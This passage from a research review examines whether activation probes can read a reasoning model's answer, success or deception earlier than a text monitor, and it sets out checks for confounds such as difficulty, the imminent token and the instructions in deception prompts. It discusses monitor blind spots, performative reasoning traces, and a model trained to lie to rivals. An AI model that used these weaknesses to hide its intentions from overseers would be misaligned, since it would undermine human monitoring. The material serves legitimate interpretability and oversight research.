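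In one example, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned option B a probability of over 90% from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

To summarize the curves, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 20% to 95%, the slopes are 0.20 and 0.75, a difference of 0.55. The table shows the differences they measured, averaged along the trace.

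| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers are differences in the rate of improvement, not gaps in accuracy. If a probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the measure would be zero. The 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 means the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate on hard questions. The result for GPT-OSS 120B is less clear, since its value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU-Redux.

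The probes were trained on MMLU-Redux, which may also have made them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond traces, where they averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS 120B. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same contrast between the two sets of questions.

Smaller models revealed less at the start of the trace. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU-Redux test on four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% for the largest (32 billion). The same questions are harder for a small model, which has to work out more of its answers in the trace. The exact differences between sizes are uncertain because the probes for the two largest models gave erratic results from layer to layer.

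### What the text monitor was asked

The instructions for the text monitor explain part of the gap on MMLU-Redux. The monitor had to predict the model's choice, but it was supposed to avoid solving the question itself, treat a discussion of the options as neutral and prefer "N/A" to a guess. An "N/A" never matches the final answer, so the monitor's accuracy stays low until the reasoning contains a hint of the model's choice, even if that choice is predictable earlier.

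The comparison therefore shows when the trace reveals the answer, but a reader may be able to predict it much earlier. On an easy question, a capable reader could work out the correct option and assume that DeepSeek-R1 would choose it too. If the reader and the model were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the reader would predict the model's answer at least 81% of the time without seeing any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues didn't test a monitor that was allowed to guess, so their results don't show how much the activations add to a good prediction from the text.

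The restriction makes more sense for safety monitoring. A reader can't discover an agent's plan to sabotage a task by working out how to do the task properly. The reader needs some sign of the plan in the text, and this experiment shows that a model can lean strongly towards an option for a long time without showing any sign of it.

### Backtracking and stopping early

Models often write "wait" or "actually" and appear to change course. To find out whether these moments reflect real uncertainty, Boppana and colleagues had a language model label them in the traces. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces.

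The confident traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The moments were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, but they still appeared when its confidence never dropped. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

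Reconsiderations also didn't consistently follow shifts in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, they were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the number of steps counted, so a monitor can't assume that "wait" marks the point where the model's answer changed.

Sometimes the text and the probe's prediction change at the same step. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to option C. A monitor that had treated the 90% prediction as final would have recorded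 the wrong answer.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning early and give the probe's prediction as the answer. This requires the probe to be well calibrated, meaning that its predictions at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS 120B, the savings were 61% on MMLU-Redux, with 95% of the accuracy kept, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, with 98% kept.

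### A short planning horizon

Xu and colleagues used a probe they call Tele-Lens to test how far ahead a model plans. The probe passes the activation at one position through a small trained network, then uses the model's own output layer to turn the result into probabilities for words. They trained separate versions to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the reasoning.

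The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks. Of the twelve tasks, three required a step-by-step procedure, five involved mathematics or logic, and four relied mainly on knowledge or reading. The researchers rewrote the mathematics problems as multiple-choice questions so that the probe could choose from a fixed list of answers.

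One procedure was parity, in which the models had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a string. In 71270777577717, for example, the digit 7 appears nine times, so the answer is "odd". The models went through the digits one by one in their reasoning. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Position of the reading | Task-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
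|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The task-trained model answered 98% of these questions correctly, so the prompt nearly determined its answer before the reasoning began. The probe still couldn't read the answer until the model had counted the last digit. This is a practical case of the earlier hash-function example.

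The probe was still at chance after the second-to-last digit, which is more surprising. By then the model only had to combine its count with one more digit, which was already in the prompt, and this seems simple enough to do in one pass. Either the model didn't compute the result even one step early, or it stored the result where a probe on a single position couldn't detect it.

In another task, the model had to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Again, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

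On the knowledge tasks, which were commonsense questions and MMLU, the probe's accuracy instead jumped near the beginning of the trace. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a rough "gist" of the answer, because on almost every task it was correct less often than Qwen3-32B was when made to answer without reasoning. The comparison doesn't rule out a more precise early answer, since the probe was a small network reading one activation, while the direct answer used the whole model.

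The other predictions also suggested a short horizon. For the task-trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens. The probe could predict tokens further ahead on parity and path-finding, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. It could also predict the length of the reasoning on parity, but there the length depends on the number of digits in the prompt. Its length predictions were unreliable on path-finding, where the length depends on a path the model hasn't traced yet.

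Xu and colleagues used the early signal to decide when to skip reasoning. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, they had the model answer directly. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16% of commonsense questions, 12% of MMLU questions and no parity questions. Across all tasks, it skipped reasoning only 2.8% of the time on average and lost almost no accuracy. A probe reading from a single position was rarely confident enough to replace the reasoning, even on questions where it was often right.

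### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

Several studies predict whether the model's answer will be correct, without identifying the answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems and trained linear probes on the first few tokens of its reasoning. After four tokens, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84.

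Much of this score could come from detecting hard problems. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe that detected only which group a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. David also measured the two groups separately, which removes this advantage. The AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones after four tokens, and 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. Some problems within each group are still harder than others, so detecting difficulty could still raise a probe's score.

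David's limit of 512 tokens per response may also have affected the result. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, solved 98% of multiple-choice problems from the same collection, and its reasoning averaged almost 10,000 characters. Therefore, many of David's incorrect responses were probably unfinished, and the probe may have been predicting which problems had short solutions.

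Within each difficulty group, the accuracy of David's probe stayed nearly constant as the reasoning went on. Its overall accuracy fell, but only 566 of the 1,500 traces reached the last test point, and most of those were for hard problems.

Researchers can fully control for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 traces per question from four models and used a probe to read the activations about 15% of the way through. The probe distinguished correct from incorrect traces with an average AUROC between 0.66 and 0.72 on three sets of problems when the traces came from different questions. The average fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 for traces from the same question, so the probe had mostly learned which questions the model could solve.

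One of the twelve combinations of model and problem set was an exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for long reasoning, scored 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them on grade-school mathematics. This could be a real early sign that a particular attempt would succeed, though it comes from a single combination.

He and colleagues also forced two of the models to answer early in their reasoning on the grade-school problems, sampling 128 answers per prefix. Almost none of these answers were correct, yet a probe could already predict fairly well whether the finished trace would be correct. A probe can therefore predict success before the model has an answer.

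*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 for predicting correctness from the first 20% of a response. The study used only three responses for each of 86 questions, and for most questions all three were correct or all three were incorrect, so it couldn't reliably separate the quality of an attempt from the difficulty of the question.

Differences between attempts at the same question became easier to read later in the trace. He and colleagues trained probes directly on pairs of attempts, and in the final stage the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. They also steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the activations of successful attempts. On grade-school mathematics, steering in the first stage raised accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%, while steering in either of the last two stages changed nothing, even though the outcome was easiest to predict late in the trace.

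### Probe trajectories

A series of probe readings may reveal more than any single reading. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token and used the resulting curve, which they call a probe trajectory, as data for a second classifier. They tested this method on seven reasoning models, predicting whether the final response would be harmful and whether the answer to a math problem would be wrong.

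Readings from single tokens were too unstable to use, with the predicted probability changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The team solved this by storing the highest value so far of each feature the probe computes. If two features have the values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4) at three successive tokens, the stored values are (0.2, 0.9) at the first token, then (0.7, 0.9) at the second and third. The probe uses only text the model has already written. The predicted probability of harm can still fall even though the stored values never do, because high values of some features count against harm.

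This change raised the average AUROC for harmful responses from 0.72 to 0.93. Averaging over the prefix worked almost as well, at 0.91, but the average changes more slowly as the trace grows.

The second classifier used features of the curve such as its trend, variability and final level. These features helped most when the original probe did badly. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the original probe's AUROC for harmful responses was below 0.70, they raised it by 0.217 on average.

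Some of these weak probes ranked cases backwards. For Gemma-4 12B on one set of harmful requests, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.307. Reversing its scores would raise that to 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained on examples from that set reached 0.933, and one trained on a different set reached 0.802. The shape of the curve therefore seems to add information, but less than the jump from 0.307 suggests.

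Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while predictions of harmful responses improved gradually. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the early mathematical signal to mean that faulty reasoning is unstable from the start. Results from He and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the classifier detected which problems were hard. Comparing several attempts at each problem would help to distinguish between these explanations.

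### What the model can compute without writing

Boppana and colleagues found answers that were readable from the start, while Xu and colleagues found some that became readable only at the last step. The two results are consistent if how early an answer can be read depends on how much the model can work out in one pass. Xu and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-32B's accuracy with and without reasoning support this explanation.

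| Task | Guessing | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Early signal of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 47% | 81% | none |
| Path-finding | 50% | 45% | 97% | none |
| Largest sum | 10% | 8% | 95% | none |
| Commonsense questions | 20% | 78% | 82% | clear |
| MMLU | 25% | 79% | 91% | clear |

On the first three tasks, the model can't answer without writing out the steps, so a probe has no answer to find at the start of the trace. On the last two, the model can usually recall the answer from the question. GPQA-Diamond falls in between. Qwen3-32B answered 43% of Xu and colleagues' GPQA questions correctly without reasoning and 64% with it, which fits the gradual rise that Boppana and colleagues saw.

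In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the text. They define a model's limit as the longest chain it can complete without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds on this limit for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote software that can do the same for other networks. The parity result suggests that models don't always compute an answer early, even when the computation falls within the limit.

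Two other experiments found answers that depended on the written steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) made two small Qwen models answer grade-school mathematics problems after the first step of their reasoning. They were already correct on fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested models trained by reinforcement learning. In nearly all of them, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own trace.

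Difficulty alone doesn't predict which traces will be performative. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations gave the correct answer a probability above 30% and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 62% of steps on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard set, agreement was between 70% and 81%. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, it was between 4% and 37%, even though one of the models solved 98% of them.

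Li and colleagues also found that the internal signal and the text tended to agree less on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to contradict the explanation based on what a model can compute in one pass. However, the planning problems account for much of the correlation, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

Their measure also differs from the others in ways that could lower agreement. It tracks the correct answer even when the model prefers another one, and it counts the answer as stated once it appears anywhere in the text, including in a list of options. The internal signal is the probability of the answer as a word, so it may rise because the model is about to mention an option it won't choose. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tries to separate being about to mention an answer from having chosen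 it.

A developer can run the model on a new task without reasoning before relying on early readings for that task. If the model does no better than guessing, a probe at the start of the trace is unlikely to find the answer, though it may still predict whether the model will succeed. If the model does almost as well as it does with reasoning, an early reading is more promising, but the Python example shows that the answer can still change.

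## Checking what a successful probe has read

A probe that predicts a model's answer may be reading something that usually accompanies the answer, such as the difficulty of the question or the word the model is about to write. The table lists ways to test for this, in the order one would run them, from checks on recorded traces to experiments that change the model's activations.

| Check | False conclusion it helps to prevent |
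|---|---|
| Classifier on the prefix text alone | The activations reveal something a reader of the text would miss |
| Shuffled labels | The probe beats chance, when chance is higher than assumed |
| Matched length, position and difficulty | The probe can tell how a particular attempt will end |
| Competing target at the same position | The model has settled on an answer |
| Planted signal | The activations don't contain the answer, because the probe didn't find it |
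| New prompts and tasks | The probe has found a general sign of the behavior |
| Intervention | The model uses what the probe reads |

### The text alone

Researchers train a second classifier on the text of the same prefixes, with the same labels and train-test split. The text determines the activations, so the comparison measures only how easily each kind of classifier can find the information. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations reveal more than the text does.

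In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and used a language model to mark the main events. At the end of each event, probes predicted whether a later event would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a prediction based only on how common each type of change was. The team then trained classifiers on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from a passage. The probes beat these classifiers only for the next event, so their success on later events doesn't show that the models plan four events ahead.

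A probe's apparent advantage also depends on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which families of physics questions would expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its output. With only 135 families, the smaller difference could easily be chance.

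The benefit of reading activations also depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was at most about three percentage points better than the best prompt-based classifier at predicting whether an answer would be correct. It was 7.4 points better than a word-based classifier at predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer.

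### Shuffled labels

Researchers next shuffle the labels among the training cases and train the probe again. Each label is as common as before but is now unrelated to the case it is attached to. If the new probe still scores above the assumed chance level, either that level is wrong or information is leaking from the training cases into the test.

Han, Kim and Jeon ran into this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained a probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning about four-option questions to predict the next option the model would mention, at points where that option was not the model's final answer. Guessing among the other three options should succeed 33% of the time, but a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 42.6%. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some letters more likely than others. The real probe was right 79.4% of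 the time, but the team followed its own rule and did not count the result as support for its main claim.

A large probe can also memorize its training cases. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size on a set of artificial puzzles to find the final answer before the model began reasoning. Accuracy rose from 30% to 96% on the training cases but stayed between 16% and 19% on new cases, where guessing gives about 18%.

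To avoid inflating the score through the choice of layer, Mendi and Bent chose the layer in *Why2Speak* using only the training cases.

### Matched length, position and difficulty

David compared the early predictions of success on mathematics problems with predictions from the length of the prefix and the model's uncertainty about its next token. The early predictions had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, while those from length and uncertainty reached at most 0.59. However, neither length nor uncertainty measures how hard the problem is.

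Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates difficulty from the progress of an attempt. The AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and the two attempts in a pair can come from the same problem or from different problems. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

AUROC(all pairs) = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

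Suppose a model makes four attempts at an easy problem and solves it three times, then makes four attempts at a hard problem and solves it once. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a success and a failure, and in six of them both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that detects only which problem an attempt belongs to, and scores the easy one higher, ties on these six pairs, and each tie counts as 0.5. It ranks nine of the other ten pairs correctly. Its AUROC is (6 × 0.5 + 9) / 16 = 0.75, even though it can't distinguish successes from failures on the same problem.

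David used one attempt per problem, so λ was zero and his score could not show whether the probe detected anything about the attempt itself. Bulut repeated the test on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Across problems, a probe applied after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849, close to David's result. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, and it stayed at chance at nine later test points, up to token 512.

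To test how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and predicted the success of each from the model's other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution itself. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained to tell apart attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. With a separate probe for each problem, scores reached 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens on three of the 22 problems. On two of those three, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with little reasoning. Bulut replayed the traces through a compressed version of the model, which may have obscured a weak signal. Still, the result agrees with He and colleagues' comparison of attempts at the same question.

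*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan, Su and colleagues, also compares attempts at the same problem, and its probe gave wrong traces higher error scores than correct ones. However, as Bulut points out, the probe read complete traces in this comparison. The comparison therefore doesn't confirm the paper's finding that the first reasoning step predicts an error.

What a probe detects also depends on where it reads. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, recommends taking the reading before any token that depends on the property being probed. A probe that reads after the answer might detect that the model answered well, which a researcher could mistake for a sign that it had seen the question before. The paper suggests reporting the later reading too, because the gap between the two shows how much the answer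 contributed.

Researchers can test whether a probe only detects position in the trace by scoring it separately on each part. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports this test for a probe that sorts Qwen3-8B's reasoning steps by type. The probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.97 in each fifth of the trace.

Researchers can sometimes build the matching into the test. In *Before the Choice*, Sion wanted to read a path that a model had not chosen. In the early version of the test, identifying the chosen path could be enough to work out the target. Sion then made pairs of puzzles in which the model's choice and the other two candidates, B and C, stayed the same, but the target was B in one puzzle and C in the other. A classifier given only the choice and the candidates has to give the same answer for both puzzles in a pair, so it gets at most half right. The probe got 52.1% right,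 too close to 50% to show that it had found the path.

### The word the model is about to write

Just before a model writes "B", its activations must contain what it needs to produce "B". If a probe's output is B at that moment, the probe may have detected the word or option the model is about to write, called the imminent emission, rather than a decision.

Han and colleagues tested for this by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and one to predict its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the prompt and no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them by writing out its reasoning. In each correct response, they looked for a wrong candidate that the model named before it first named the right one, and took the token just before the wrong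 candidate's name. This gave 353 positions, and the two targets differed at all of them.

The probes predicted the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221. The levels of chance differ slightly. With five candidates, a guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next candidate is never the correct one at these positions, so a probe that has learned to exclude the correct one can guess among four. Averaged over the puzzles, chance was 0.234 for the next candidate and 0.186 for the final answer. The emission gap compares how far each probe is above its own level of chance:

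(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The published value is 0.696, because the inputs above are rounded. The table shows this result with two others.

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
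| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction result is weaker evidence because too few traces named a wrong candidate first and the team had to include positions after the correct answer appeared.

The readings in the first row come from the model's last layer, which has to prepare the next token. But the pattern was the same from layer 20 of 32 onwards, with accuracy of at least 0.906 for the next candidate and near chance for the final answer.

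Han and colleagues also measured how accurately the final answer could be read near the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before that point, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A probe trained mostly on positions like the last one before the answer could learn to read the next word. It might then output each wrong candidate as that candidate came up in the reasoning.

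Nearby words can have a similar effect. *Committed Before Reasoning* used a language model to read activations during the car-wash riddle. When "walk" was the only option within 25 tokens of the reading, this reader answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. Both options appeared nearby in 81% of the readings, so most of the results could be checked without this problem.

### A case where the final answer dominates

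Han and colleagues found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B when it reasoned at length about MMLU questions. This time they used an attention probe over the whole prefix, as Boppana and colleagues had, and included every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the probe for the next option.

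This final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option letter, so it was not simply reading the next option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just solving the questions either.

The two scores can't measure how much information the activations contain about each target, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option keeps changing. A predictor that always gave the best single letter for each question would be right every time about the final answer but only 57.7% of the time about the next option.

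This experiment and the one on DecisionDepth differed in model, task, positions and type of probe. To separate the effects of these differences, Han and colleagues tried to run both tasks on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly. Training error fell for only 2 of the 12 probes on Qwen3.5-4B. On Qwen3-8B, one probe at each of the two layers ended with a larger error than it started with. The team had decided beforehand not to calculate accuracies if this happened, so it has no matched results for DecisionDepth.

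Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also failed a preliminary training check, and the team analyzed it only as an exploratory result. The final answer was again easier to read, by 35.6 points at layer 19. The same model therefore showed both orders in different settings, which suggests that the order can reverse without a change of model. The cause is unknown because the other differences between the settings were not varied separately.

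A strong reading of the final answer on MMLU is consistent with Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to similar questions can be read early. A monitor for a new task should still include a probe for the next option, because the DecisionDepth results show that a probe can read either the final answer or the next option without reading the other.

### A planted signal

When a probe scores near chance, researchers can test whether it would have found the answer by adding a known signal to the activations and retraining the probe. Han and colleagues did this at the DecisionDepth positions described above, using three strengths of the vector that represents the correct candidate.

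| Strength of the added signal | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| One thirtieth | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| One tenth | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| Full | 0.975 | 0.867 |

The probe detected a signal at a tenth of full strength in both models, so it would probably have found the final answer if the answer had already been present in the same form and at that strength. At a thirtieth of full strength, accuracy rose slightly in one model and fell slightly in the other, which is probably noise.

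The test doesn't rule out that the model stores the answer in another form. The researchers chose the direction of the added vector, but the model may use a different direction, spread the answer over several positions, or encode it in a way that this simple probe can't read. On logical deduction, the probe didn't detect the added signal at a tenth of full strength, scoring 0.177 where chance was 0.173, so its failure to find the final answer on that task is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

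In another experiment, Han and colleagues looked for the model's answer to MMLU questions at the end of the prompt. Their first probe failed to detect a planted signal, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then represented each option by its place in the list instead of its text. The new probe detected a planted signal at a tenth of full strength with 88.2% accuracy, but found the model's real answer only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result doesn't contradict the early readings by Boppana and colleagues, who used different models, layers and positions.

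The probes that didn't train in the matched comparison are even weaker evidence that the information is absent, because they had not learned to read anything. If a report had given only their accuracy, readers could easily have mistaken the training failure for a finding about the model.

### New prompts and tasks

A probe may learn a feature of its training data that is unrelated to the behavior it should detect. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes for errors in tool calls had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 on new examples from the same dataset, but the performance of probes tested on a different dataset peaked at only about 0.70 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues' probe for the log-odds of an answer also did much worse on a reworded prompt.

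A small change in the input can make a probe fail. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typing error sharply changes the activation at the misspelled word, and that the change fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads the activation at that word can fail, while one that reads a few tokens later still works. The paper cites an estimate that more than 40% of messages to language models contain spelling or grammar errors, so test prompts should include such errors too.

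Even a probe that passes these tests may not predict the outcome well. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished these problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings, and still worked when entire problems or a whole type of error were held out for testing. But among the problems with an inserted error, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. They had learned to detect an error in the text, and the model sometimes recovered from it. A probe meant to predict wrong answers needs training labels that record whether the final answer was wrong.

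### Confounding by instructions

To train many deception probes, researchers use pairs of system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation. They tell the model to pretend to be honest in one prompt and to pretend to be deceptive in the other. Researchers then insert the same factual statement as the model's response to both, and train the probe to identify which prompt came before the statement. They then use the probe to look for deception elsewhere.

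In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, statements, layers and choice of tokens. On the same test data, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the team varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, two probes with the same name can almost certainly behave very differently because of a few words in their training prompts.

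Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different prompts capture different kinds of intention. But the label depends only on which prompt the model received, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction or the model playing a role. Their examples are consistent with this. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction, and when a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should play down certain facts, it flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. On one set of questions where models lie under pressure, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

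*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone can produce a probe score below 0.5, which might otherwise suggest that a deceptive model hides the truth from the probe. In this experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it has to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task requires |
|---|---|---|
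| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same. If researchers train a probe only on these conversations, the labels don't determine which of the two it will follow when a rival asks. If it follows the required answer perfectly, its AUROC for the truth will be 0 on conversations with rivals.

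Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Since the required answer to a rival was the opposite of the true bit, the probe's AUROC for the required answer was 0.994. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, read the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The activations therefore still contained the true bit in a readable form, but the first probe had learned to read something else.

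The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying yet. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with prompts in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 later, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably lied to rivals in this version of the test.

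Retraining a probe for each new condition can create another false impression. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had made the model hide the truth. A single probe, trained on one other prompt and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. With one of the prompts, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the unchanged probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one scored 0.080. An unchanged probe isn't always better, since one fell to 0.282 on the version with the number comparison. Reporting results from both kinds of probe helps show whether the model's activations changed or only the probe did.

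### Text the model did not write

In the prompt pairs above, the model reads a statement that researchers inserted into its response. A model can process inserted text differently from text it wrote itself. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's. They also located the directions in a Llama model's activations that represent how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the next one is. With the same model and conversation format, the directions for its own responses were nearly at right angles to those for another model's responses.

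A probe that learns one of these directions from other models' text may measure almost nothing on the model's own text. The experiment covered only surprise and uncertainty, so it doesn't show that probes for decisions or deception fail the same way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found a smaller effect when it trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Switching part of the training data from web text to that model's own reasoning raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274.

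In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier steps in an agent's work with wrong ones and tested probes that classify the next step as correct or incorrect. The probes were trained on error-free prefixes, where a step that fits the preceding text is usually also correct. Their performance fell sharply when the prefix contained errors. The team then built cases in which the wrong next step continued an earlier error and the correct one repaired it. Here the probes performed at or below chance, because they tended to give higher scores to the step that fitted the text. Probes that used the model's attention patterns did much better. Because the errors were inserted, part of the decline may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the errors.

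The safest training data for a monitor is therefore text that the monitored model wrote, including traces in which it made mistakes. When developers have to train on other text, they should at least test the probe on such traces.

### Steering and swapping activations

The checks so far concern what information a probe can read. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations, as Cox, Esakkiraja and their colleagues did when they steered models' answers and tool choices.

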